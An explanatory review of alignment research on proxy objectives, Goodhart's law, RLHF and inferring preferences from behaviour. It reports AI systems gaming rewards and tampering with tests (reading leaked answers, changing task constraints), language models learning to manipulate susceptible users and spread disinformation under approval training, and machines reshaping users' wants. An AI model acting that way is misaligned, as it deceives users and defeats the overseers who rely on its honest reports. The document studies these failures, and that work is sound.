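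Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) brings in human judgment that nobody could have written down as a formula. But developers then optimise the system against the fitted reward model as a fixed objective, as in the standard model, except that the proxy is learned rather than written. In an assistance game, the assistant's payoff depends on what the person wants, so it gains nothing by fooling her, whereas under RLHF the payoff is a rater's approval. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this rewards deception wherever raters can be fooled.

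Training a model on user approval can teach it to manipulate users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of these users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. A milder case reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after users found it excessively flattering. The company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery.

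RLHF also gives a model little reason to find out what its user means. Suppose someone asks for a summary of "the important part" of a contract, and there is a 60 per cent chance that she means the payment terms. A rater who sees one answer at a time might give a correct guess 10 points, a wrong guess 0 and a clarifying question 4. Guessing earns 6 on average, so training favours guessing. If the rater scored the whole conversation instead, the question would lead to a correct summary and earn perhaps 9 points, after a deduction for the delay. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) measured something close to this by having a simulated user reveal complete instructions bit by bit. Across 15 models, performance was 39 per cent lower on average than when the models received the whole instruction at once, and they tended to stick to an early guess. Those models are now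 more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

Developers have added written principles to the ratings. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of principles, and developers train it on the improved versions. A model then compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and its choices replace many of the human ratings. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and whose instructions take priority when the company, a software developer and a user disagree. Such documents are easier to inspect and debate than a reward model, though they have their own problems as statements of human values.

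A constitution is a written objective, so the lesson of inverse reward design applies to it. Its writers had certain situations in mind, and their silence about others is weak evidence of what they would want there. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 partly reflects this view, since it explains the reasons for its rules and calls for judgment in cases the rules don't cover. Its approach to correction differs from Russell's. Claude is meant to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, even when it is confident in its own reasoning. This is closer to Carey's hard-wired switch than to deference that comes from uncertainty, and it avoids the problem of deference fading as confidence grows. But Carey wanted a small module that engineers could verify, and a disposition spread through a huge network by training is hard to check.

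Language models infer a good deal about their users from context, and they sometimes ask questions. But they lack two things that make this behaviour dependable in an assistance game: explicit probabilities over what a particular user wants, and a payoff that depends on whether she gets it. Laidlaw and colleagues outline, but did not test, a way for developers to supply both. Developers would write a large set of tasks, have one language model play a user with a hidden task, and train the assistant over whole conversations. Another model that knows the task would judge the result. For programming, the hidden task could be a set of tests that the finished code must pass, which would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs the user had not noticed. This training would remove the reward for fooling the user, but the assistant would still be learning to satisfy a simulated person and an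 artificial judge, and any flaw in either would become part of its objective.

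## What goes wrong when an objective leaves something out?

Nearly every objective leaves something out, usually without much harm. A thermostat's objective leaves out the heating bill, but its owner can turn it down when the bill arrives. The case against the standard model depends on the stronger claim that a machine good enough at pursuing an incomplete objective will leave people worse off than if they had never switched it on. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which that claim is true.

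### A model with something missing

In their model, a person's utility U depends on L attributes of the world and rises with each of them. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states s are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so once resources are fully used, increasing one attribute requires decreasing another. Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall. The person cannot change the world herself. She gives a robot a proxy that counts only J of the L attributes, with J smaller than L, and the robot raises the proxy in small steps until it can go no higher.

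Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a service that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, which compete for users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure and wellbeing is extremely hard, so the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. In their calculation, utility rises at first, levels off and then drops below its starting point. The same happens when the proxy counts any other pair of these attributes.

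As a smaller example, suppose someone splits twelve units of effort among three attributes, and her utility is the sum of their square roots. An equal split gives the highest possible utility, √4 + √4 + √4 = 6. If a robot instead maximises a proxy that counts only the first two attributes, it moves all the effort out of the third and ends at (6, 6, 0). This raises the proxy from 4 to about 4.9 but lowers utility from 6 to about 4.9.

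With natural logarithms in place of square roots, the robot makes the same choices, but the logarithm of a number falls without limit as the number approaches zero.

| Effort left for the third attribute | Proxy, square roots | Utility, square roots | Proxy, logarithms | Utility, logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 1 | 4.69 | 5.69 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 0.1 | 4.88 | 5.19 | 3.57 | 1.26 |
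| 0.01 | 4.90 | 5.00 | 3.58 | −1.02 |
| 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 | 3.58 | no lower limit |

Removing the last tenth of a unit raises the logarithmic proxy by less than 0.02, but the robot still removes it because the proxy includes no penalty for doing so.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were not, the robot could reduce it a little further and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy counts. The final state can still be better than the starting one. For example, someone who started with all twelve units in the third attribute would have a utility of about 3.5, and even the careless robot would improve on that.

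The main theorem concerns how bad the end state can be. Pick any level of utility u, however low. Full optimisation of an incomplete proxy pushes utility below u if two conditions hold:

- The possible states with utility of at least u form a compact set. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u.
- At least one omitted attribute has a sufficiently low floor.

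The first condition holds when returns diminish in a fairly strong sense. Each attribute must contribute separately to utility and to resource use, each further unit must use at least some minimum amount of resources, and the utility gained per unit of resource must shrink towards zero as the attribute grows. The condition is also necessary, because without it a robot could maximise some incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to u or above.

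The unbounded loss comes from the second condition. With square roots, the third attribute contributes 2 to utility at the equal split, so losing all of it lowers utility by at most 2. With logarithms, the loss has no limit, because the attribute in the model is then the logarithm of effort, which has no lower bound. The harm an omission can do therefore depends on how bad things can get in the respect the designer left out. A chemical plant that ignores the river can poison a town, which is much worse than the boredom a music service can cause by ignoring variety.

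The result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) is less surprising than it may look. In the reviews NeurIPS published, one referee complained that the assumption that utility and cost rise with every attribute was "doing a lot of work", and said the theorem showed little more than that a robot free to go arbitrarily far can do arbitrary damage. Another objected that real systems have narrow tasks and that engineers test their objectives before release. Rohin Shah, who edits the Alignment Newsletter, welcomed the formal model but doubts that utility maximisers with the wrong reward are the right picture of the danger from AI. These objections concern how far the theorem applies, and they seem fair. The theorem describes what unlimited optimisation leads to, but doesn't show that any particular system will optimise that hard.

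Listing every attribute would not remove the problem. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) studies proxies that count everything people care about but get the trade-offs wrong. In the twelve-unit example, suppose a proxy counts all three square roots but gives the first ten times the weight of each of the others. Maximizing this proxy gives roughly (11.8, 0.1, 0.1), which is worth 4.1 to the person, less than she got from the proxy that ignored an attribute. In the worst case, such a proxy leads to the state people value least among those where nothing can improve without something else getting worse. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the same work, notes that these results prove only that catastrophic proxies exist. How likely training is to produce one remains an open question.

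### Limiting side effects and updating the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. Both are easiest to follow from an unequal start, such as (1, 4, 7), where utility, the sum of the square roots, is 5.65.

The first remedy is to forbid side effects by requiring the robot to leave every omitted attribute unchanged. The third attribute then stays at 7, and the robot can only divide the other five units more evenly. It reaches (2.5, 2.5, 7), which has a utility of 5.81. Since nothing outside the proxy has changed, every gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. But the robot must hold steady a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried to approximate this by penalising changes to the world in general, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect it to remain hard to do robustly. A NeurIPS referee pointed out that it may also be undesirable, since a robot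 whose proxy omits the height of a growing tree would have to keep cutting the tree back.

The other remedy is to update the objective during use. At regular intervals, the person checks the state of the world and either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off. Even this fails if the robot is wasteful, because it might destroy any amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a counted one. The person's safest choice would then be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces omitted attributes only as much as it needs to increase the counted ones.

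She should count the attributes with the highest sensitivity, the utility that one more unit of resource would add. At (1, 4, 7) the sensitivities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.19, so the proxy counts the first two attributes. If the robot always takes the step that raises the proxy most, it begins by moving three units from the third attribute to the first. She should stop it at the resulting state, (4, 4, 4), where utility is 6 and all sensitivities are equal. If she comes back too late, the robot continues to (6, 6, 0), which leaves her worse off than when it started.

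This remedy works only if the robot changes the world slowly relative to how often she checks and does not obstruct her when she wants to change the proxy. She must also know her own sensitivities. The referee who raised the tree objected that computing them requires the true utility function, and anyone who had it could simply give it to the robot. This is a fair objection to the proof, but in practice people can often tell what they are shortest of at the moment without being able to describe everything they want. They can be wrong about that as well.

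Combining the remedies gives a stronger guarantee. If the person includes only the most and least sensitive attributes in the objective each round, and the robot keeps the other attributes unchanged, the process converges to the best possible state. Starting from (1, 4, 7), this takes one round, in which the robot moves three units from the third attribute to the first and reaches (4, 4, 4).

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes a test of something close to the second remedy on language models. The researchers ran four rounds of RLHF rather than the usual one, each time collecting preferences between the newest model's answers to 1,000 instructions and refitting the reward model. A much larger reward model stood in for the human raters, so the researchers could measure the "true" score as well as the proxy. Over-optimisation shrank from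 round to round, and pooling the preferences from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest. For most methods the gains diminished after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every design. The experiment is a favourable test of the idea because the language model had only 410 million parameters and simulated ratings don't vary with tiredness or changes of mind, as human ratings do.

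### When an incomplete objective does little harm

The general version of the problem is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the law does not always hold, and that whether it does depends on how the measure's errors are distributed, especially how common very large errors are.

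Suppose a buyer scores a thousand suppliers whose true quality runs from 0 to 10. If no score is off by more than 1, the top scorer has a true quality of at least 8, and the buyer loses little by trusting the scores. But suppose one score in a thousand contains a typing error that adds 100. The chance of at least one such error is 1 per cent among ten suppliers and 63 per cent among a thousand, and when it happens, the top scorer is a supplier whose score is wrong. Searching among more suppliers is then useless, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the weak form of Goodhart's law. In the strong form it is harmful, as it would be here if the worst suppliers were the most likely to falsify their figures. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes a benign case, in which extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors. If a few suppliers are in fact a hundred times better than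 the rest, the buyer should choose the top scorer.

A proxy can also be safe because the machine does not optimise it too far. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that as a system optimises a proxy, true reward commonly rises at first and falls later. Designers who know an upper limit on how far the proxy diverges from the true reward can calculate when to stop, though stopping early may sacrifice some true reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a similar result, which it names Goldilocks' law. However little information people give about what they want, some proxy based on it improves on the present situation if the machine's capabilities are sufficiently constrained. If the machine is sufficiently capable, optimising a proxy leads to catastrophe unless people have given an astronomically large amount of information.

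A proxy that works well with a weak optimiser may fail with a stronger one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a mechanism called extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes a system out of the range where the proxy and the goal went together. A weak optimiser may never leave that range, so tests that use one can miss the failure entirely.

If trouble starts when a machine departs from familiar behaviour, designers can penalise it for departing. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) turns this idea into a definition of reward hacking and a guarantee. It starts from a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving such as typical human driving. A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward, over the situations and actions that arise under the base policy, is r, with r above zero. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimised for such a proxy earns less true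 reward than the base policy does.

One test case is a traffic simulation in which a few automated cars drive among many human drivers. The true goal is to shorten everyone's total commute, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, commutes get shorter as average speed rises. But automated cars trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramp waited indefinitely.

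Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on what optimising a proxy does to the true reward. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new mix of situations and actions departs from the old one, and is zero if they are identical. If the correlation r is 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 with χ² = 1 guarantees a true gain of at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If a proxy gain of 2 requires χ² = 16, the lower limit falls to (2 − 2.4)/0.8 = −0.5, which no longer rules out a true loss. The formula suggests maximising the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ², with a smaller penalty when the correlation is stronger.

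The usual penalty in RLHF is of this kind, but it compares only actions. In a simulation of patients with diabetes, where the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, a system can give slightly less insulin each time. Every dose looks ordinary, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Penalising unusual situations as well as unusual actions catches this. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs (higher, meaning closer to zero, is better).

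| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, usual penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Training on the unpenalised proxy was disastrous in all three simulations, while adding the χ² penalty improved on the base policy in each. For traffic and glucose, the penalised proxy came close to training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, where the proxy left out the political damage decisions could cause, it achieved little of the possible improvement. These results use the penalty strength that worked best, which a designer who cannot measure the true reward would have to estimate. The guarantee also excludes anything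 the base policy never does, so a machine that relies on it cannot discover an entirely new solution, however good. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes replacing the penalty by training the system for the worst true reward that would still fit the known correlation.

### Proxy gaming by language models

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou measured how honesty changes when the proxy is an audience's approval. They had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for products, campaign messages for candidates and social media posts about news events. Another model played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who each chose between two messages. El and Zou trained the writers on the messages that the majority preferred and, in a second version, also on the audience's stated reasons. They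 used 1,024 products, candidates or articles for training and a separate 1,024 for testing. A further model checked the messages for false claims and other harms.

The largest change came when Qwen wrote social media posts and learned from the audience's reasons. The trained model won 57.5 per cent of comparisons with its original version, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent. Harmful content increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons between a trained model and its original, although El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. Both exceptions were Llama's social media posts, in which disinformation fell from 7.78 per cent to 6.64 under one training method and 5.53 under the other, while the posts became more popular. So an attribute left out of the objective does not always get worse, at least under training this light. Real people also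 preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 cases, which suggests that the simulated audience partly resembled a human one.

Models that carry out tasks with software tools can game a proxy more directly, by interfering with the test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) recorded how often models cheated in this way, for example by reading leaked answers or changing the constraints of a task. The rates ran from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Opus 4.5 also completed 88.5 per cent of the tasks, so ability does not by itself lead to cheating. Training may matter more. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same family that did not have R1-Zero's reinforcement learning and cheated in only 0.6 per cent of cases. The difference fits the view that harder optimisation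 of a score produces more gaming, but it comes from a single pair of models.

The survey warns against pooling such rates across benchmarks, and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gives a reason. It covers 21 text games with planted loopholes of four types. How often a model exploited one loophole did not predict how often it would exploit another, even one of the same type. A score of zero on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model won't exploit other loopholes.

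## Can what people want be learned from what they do?

An assistance game and a reward model fitted to ratings both depend on inferring what people want from what they do. Economists have done the same since the 1930s, when Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers through their purchases because nobody can observe their satisfaction. If a shopper can afford either apples or pears and buys pears, she reveals a preference for pears.

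### One inference in two disciplines

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, extends the shopper's case by inferring the reward behind a long sequence of actions. Economists had developed their own version, called dynamic discrete choice, in the 1980s. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives typical applications, such as using the job offers workers accept to infer what they value, or the treatments doctors choose to infer how they weigh risk against benefit.

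Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields arrived at nearly the same mathematics. In both, the probability that a person in situation s takes action a is

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/σ),

where the sum runs over every action b open to her. Q(s, a) is the value of the action to her, including whatever it leads to later, and σ measures how much her choices vary for no visible reason. Economists attribute the variation to things they cannot see, such as a sore foot that makes her take the bus. Engineers usually treat it as randomness in the choice itself.

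Values can be inferred from choices by using the formula in reverse. If a commuter walks to work on 80 per cent of dry mornings and takes the bus on the rest, then with σ at 1 the value of walking exceeds that of the bus by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers at Google fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The model improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

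Habits are a poor guide once circumstances change, which limits the simpler approach of copying what people do. Denmark has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that economists could not tell from past data how drivers would respond to a lower tax. They instead estimated what Danes want from their cars and used this to calculate what drivers would do under other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on cars and a higher one on petrol would benefit most citizens, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same point about a tax on financial trades, whose effects nobody can assess from investors' trading habits alone.

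### Many wants fit the same behaviour

Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour is not enough to determine her reward. Suppose she faces ten situations with three possible actions in each. Her reward has 30 numbers, one for each action in each situation. The frequencies of her choices give only 20 independent numbers, because in each situation the third frequency follows from the other two. Different rewards can therefore predict exactly the same behaviour, which is called the identification problem.

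We can construct a rival reward by adding a bonus when a person enters a place and subtracting it when she leaves, with an adjustment for discounting. Her best plan stays the same, so we can't tell from any record of her behaviour whether the bonus was part of what she wanted. The difference matters when the world changes. In Rawat and Rust's example, a self-driving car learns a reward from city driving. If that reward mixes up what drivers want with how city traffic moves, the car may drive well in the city but badly in the country.

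Several kinds of evidence can narrow the choice:

- **A known reward for one action.** In a study of serialised fiction, researchers assumed that a reader who gives up on a story gets zero from then on, which let them work out the value of reading another chapter.
- **A second environment.** If the same person acts in two sufficiently different environments, her behaviour determines her reward up to a constant.
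- **A known goal.** Tennis players want to win, so economists could use their serves to infer what they believe about their chances.

A wrong assumption may go unnoticed. If giving up on a story in fact leaves the reader annoyed, the model will still fit her past behaviour perfectly, but its predictions about a new pricing scheme may be wrong.

All this assumes that people choose well, given what they believe. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R). For any behaviour and any reward, there is some planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward.

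Consider a man who smokes every evening. Each of these explanations fits:

- He wants to smoke and does what he wants.
- He wants to avoid smoking and always does the opposite of what he wants.
- He wants nothing and smokes by rote.
- He wants to be healthy, likes smoking a little, and gives too much weight to the present moment.

Watching the person for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what he would do in every situation. Putting him in new surroundings would not distinguish a reward from its exact opposite either, if the planner is also reversed.

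When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Adding a short step that applies the planner to the reward makes any such program produce the behaviour too, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The first three explanations come close to this minimum, since each copies the behaviour and adds something trivial. The fourth needs more information, including which cigarettes were mistakes and how serious they were. Human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the prices people would pay for goods changed when they thought about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

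Simplicity therefore favours the wrong explanations. It also gives almost no reason to prefer the fourth explanation to its mirror image, in which the man wants to be ill and plans perversely, because reversing both parts adds almost nothing to the program. One weakness of this argument is that a program's length depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could make any explanation short. Another is that the claim that the sensible explanation is long is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments, although the mirror image is a problem even if the conjecture is false.

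They conclude that a machine needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a mistake or which rewards are plausible, and that it cannot learn these from observation alone. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Researchers have built models of particular errors into the inference, for example by estimating a person's preferences together with his tendency to overvalue the present. Asking the smoker what he wants also helps, but speech is behaviour too, so an observer has to assume that he mostly means what he says.

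Assumptions like these are hard to dispute in the smoker's case. They become contentious where people disagree about what counts as a mistake, as they might about a man who gives most of his savings to his church. Accurate prediction doesn't settle such disagreements. Rawat and Rust cite models that were fitted to one group in a field experiment and correctly predicted how another group would respond to a change. That is good evidence that the models captured how people react, but a model with both the reward and the planner reversed would have made the same predictions.

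### An impulsive and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, build one normative assumption into a model of online platforms. They compare a platform to the host of a party where a guest has almost emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, even though she hopes someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

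Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as having two selves. After each post or video, the impulsive self reacts first. If the item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to leave. The researchers count only the reflective self's benefit as the user's utility.

A simplified case, which is not their own, shows how engagement and utility separate. Suppose the first three items are worth +1 each to the user and every later one −1, and that after each item she continues with probability c. She sees 1/(1 − c) items on average, and her expected gain is

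1 + c + c² − c³/(1 − c).

At c = 0.5 she sees 2 items and gains 1.5, the most she can gain. At c = 0.9 engagement rises fivefold to 10 items, but she loses about 4.6 and would have been better off staying away.

The full model lets her do so. It has four quantities: v, the average value of an item to her while she is still interested; W, what she could have gained by spending the same time elsewhere; q, the chance after each item that her interest lasts; and p, the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. She stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and then impulse holds her for another p/(1 − p):

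expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The reflective self foresees all this and visits only if the expected utility is at least zero. The table uses v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5.

| Chance that an item hooks her (p) | Items seen per visit | Utility per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | She does not visit | 0 |

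If a platform makes its content steadily harder to leave, engagement rises until the user suddenly quits. In this example, engagement peaks at the point where she no longer gains anything from visiting.

This result does not depend on greed, because Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that cares only about its users' welfare but can observe only how long they stay. Longer visits could also mean that the content has improved, and hooks are not always bad, because content that is harder to leave may also be more valuable. They prove that maximising engagement is nearly optimal if no content has a strong hook and all of it is about equally valuable. They also point out that engagement can mislead even without a hook. For example, a platform might offer a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough.

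The platform could ask users how satisfied they are after a visit and check whether longer visits leave them happier. Surveys yield far less data than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out where engagement is a good guide to satisfaction, rather than as the only measure of it. Their paper is theoretical and does not estimate how many real platforms resemble chips. It also assumes which self's preferences count as what the user wants, and someone who regards an idle evening of videos as a good evening would separate the user's wants from her errors differently.

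### What Twitter users did and what they said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023) compared the two kinds of evidence on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 American users, they collected the ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like them.

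Tweets in the engagement-based feed were angrier than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much answers typically vary). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Users felt worse about the other side after reading them.

Across all tweets, users said they slightly preferred those chosen by the engagement ranking, by 0.06 standard deviations. They preferred the chronological selection only for political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own randomised tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so users' behaviour conflicted with their stated preferences only for political tweets.

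Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed from the ten tweets each user said they most wanted to see, out of about twenty. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based feed. But almost all the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side, and the feed contained less hostility towards the user's own side but about as much towards the other. Users' considered answers were therefore biased too, though part of the pattern may come from the small pool of tweets, which perhaps held few civil ones from political opponents.

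The audit is old, and its figures should not be used to describe today's feeds. It also captured a single moment, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The feelings a tweet produces just after someone reads it may not last. Milli and colleagues point to a longer field experiment on Facebook and Instagram, published in 2023, in which changing the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on hostility between parties over periods of up to three months.

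Asking people what they want has problems too, although results like these are sometimes taken as a reason to replace clicks with questions. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that judging about twenty tweets may have tired their participants, and on real platforms few people answer surveys or press a "do not recommend" button. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Learning from behaviour requires no extra effort from the user, and it can reveal trade-offs that she could not put into words. For example, few drivers could say how many minutes of traffic they would accept to avoid a steep hill, but a system can infer this from their trips.

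Behaviour is probably the best evidence of what people want when they make the same choice often, soon feel the result and face little temptation. Someone who dislikes a hilly route will soon stop taking it, but someone who dislikes how an app affects her evenings may still open it again tomorrow. For the app, even a few survey answers may be better evidence of what she wants than many additional clicks.

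### When the machine can change the person

The discussion so far has assumed that a person's wants stay the same while someone tries to infer them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when those wants change, and when the machine can change them. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for junk food. Later she tells it to forget that and order a burger. Even if the assistant knew everything about what she wanted at both times, it would still have to decide which request to follow.

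Their model adds a variable, θ, to the usual description of a decision problem. It represents the person's state of mind and determines how she scores whatever happens. The machine's actions can change θ as well as the world.

This gives a machine an incentive to change people. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but if he saw one he would become a believer and want more. The first scores −100 by his present standards, and each later one scores +100 by his new standards. If showing him nothing scores 0, the total after two is 0 and after three is +100. A machine that maximises his total satisfaction, as he feels it at each moment, will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it plans at least three steps ahead. It does not have to be told to manipulate him, because his state of mind is one of the things it can change to raise the score. Carroll and colleagues argue that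 recommender systems that learn to maximise long-run engagement pursue roughly this objective.

A shorter planning horizon removes this incentive but can create an incentive to recommend clickbait, which earns a click now and disappoints the user later. A system that optimizes only for the next step will choose clickbait, while one with a longer horizon may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

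Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could choose instead. Each depends on a different view of whose judgement should count.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The machine gains by making her easier to please |
| The person at the end | The machine may manipulate her freely if she approves afterwards |
| The person at the start | The machine holds her to wants she might have outgrown |
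| The person she would have become without the machine | The machine gives up on helping her grow beyond that, and may still influence her |
| The person at each moment, provided the machine does not alter how she changes | Often the machine can only do nothing |
| The person now, ignoring the future | The machine chooses clickbait |
| One version of her that someone has picked as correct | Someone must pick it, and serving it can still change her |
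| Every version she could become, none of whom may end up worse off than without the machine | Often the machine can only do nothing |

A machine that serves a person's initial preferences can harm him if those preferences change, even though it is not rewarded for winning his later approval. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A machine that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, miserable, after he no longer wanted it.

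The last objective in the table, their own proposal, allows the machine to influence someone if every version of her would be at least as well off as without the machine. Bob's case fails this test because one version of him objects to the conspiracy theories and another objects to their absence. The test is cautious by design, and it favors what would have happened without the machine, which is not always good for people.

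These toy examples prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. The worry is still realistic, because the language models that learned to manipulate susceptible simulated users had also been rewarded for approval. Carroll and colleagues assume throughout that the machine knows exactly what the person wants in every state of mind, so better inference from behaviour would not remove the problem.

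People go to teachers and therapists partly in order to change, so refusing all influence would not solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues show that the mathematics of Bob's case also fits situations in which the influence seems welcome. For example, a boy might hate his first piano lessons and later love to play. The scores could be the same as Bob's, but most people would judge the two cases differently because of how the change came about. The model cannot directly represent this difference, because it scores what happens to people but not how their wants change. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding preferences about such changes, so that someone could accept a teacher's influence and refuse an advertiser's.

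## Are preferences the right thing to aim at?

An assistant with only one user would largely satisfy Russell's principles if it knew all her preferences and never tried to change them. Several groups of critics think it could still fail her, because they consider preferences the wrong target or only part of the right one. Some want machines to meet standards that people negotiate for a particular job. Others want machines to expand what a person can do, or to work from a fuller account of what she values and why.

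### The case for preferences

In a 1977 essay, the economist John Harsanyi defended what he called preference autonomy, the principle that the final test of what is good or bad for someone is what that person wants. Russell takes a similar position in *Human Compatible*. The principle is attractive because nobody has to settle what a good life is. A monk and a stockbroker want very different lives, and a machine that serves preferences can help both. Any other aim seems to require someone who knows better than the monk what is good for him, and that could be a software company or a government.

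Harsanyi counted people's true preferences rather than the ones they show. True preferences are the ones people would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a fit state of mind to choose. A man who drinks weedkiller because he thinks it is lemonade has no true preference for weedkiller. Russell includes preferences about more than a person's own comfort. So the fact that people sometimes choose badly or care about more than themselves is not an objection to either view.

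*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects that corrections of this kind bring back the judgements Harsanyi hoped to avoid. Somebody has to decide which facts are relevant and when a person is in no state to choose. Most people would discount what a gambler wants at three in the morning after losing his rent, but nothing in his ranking of outcomes shows that it should be discounted. A defender of Harsanyi can reply that a few assumptions about error are less intrusive than a list of what is good for people. That seems right, but it concedes that the approach isn't fully neutral. This concession fits Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that nobody can infer preferences from behaviour without some normative assumptions.

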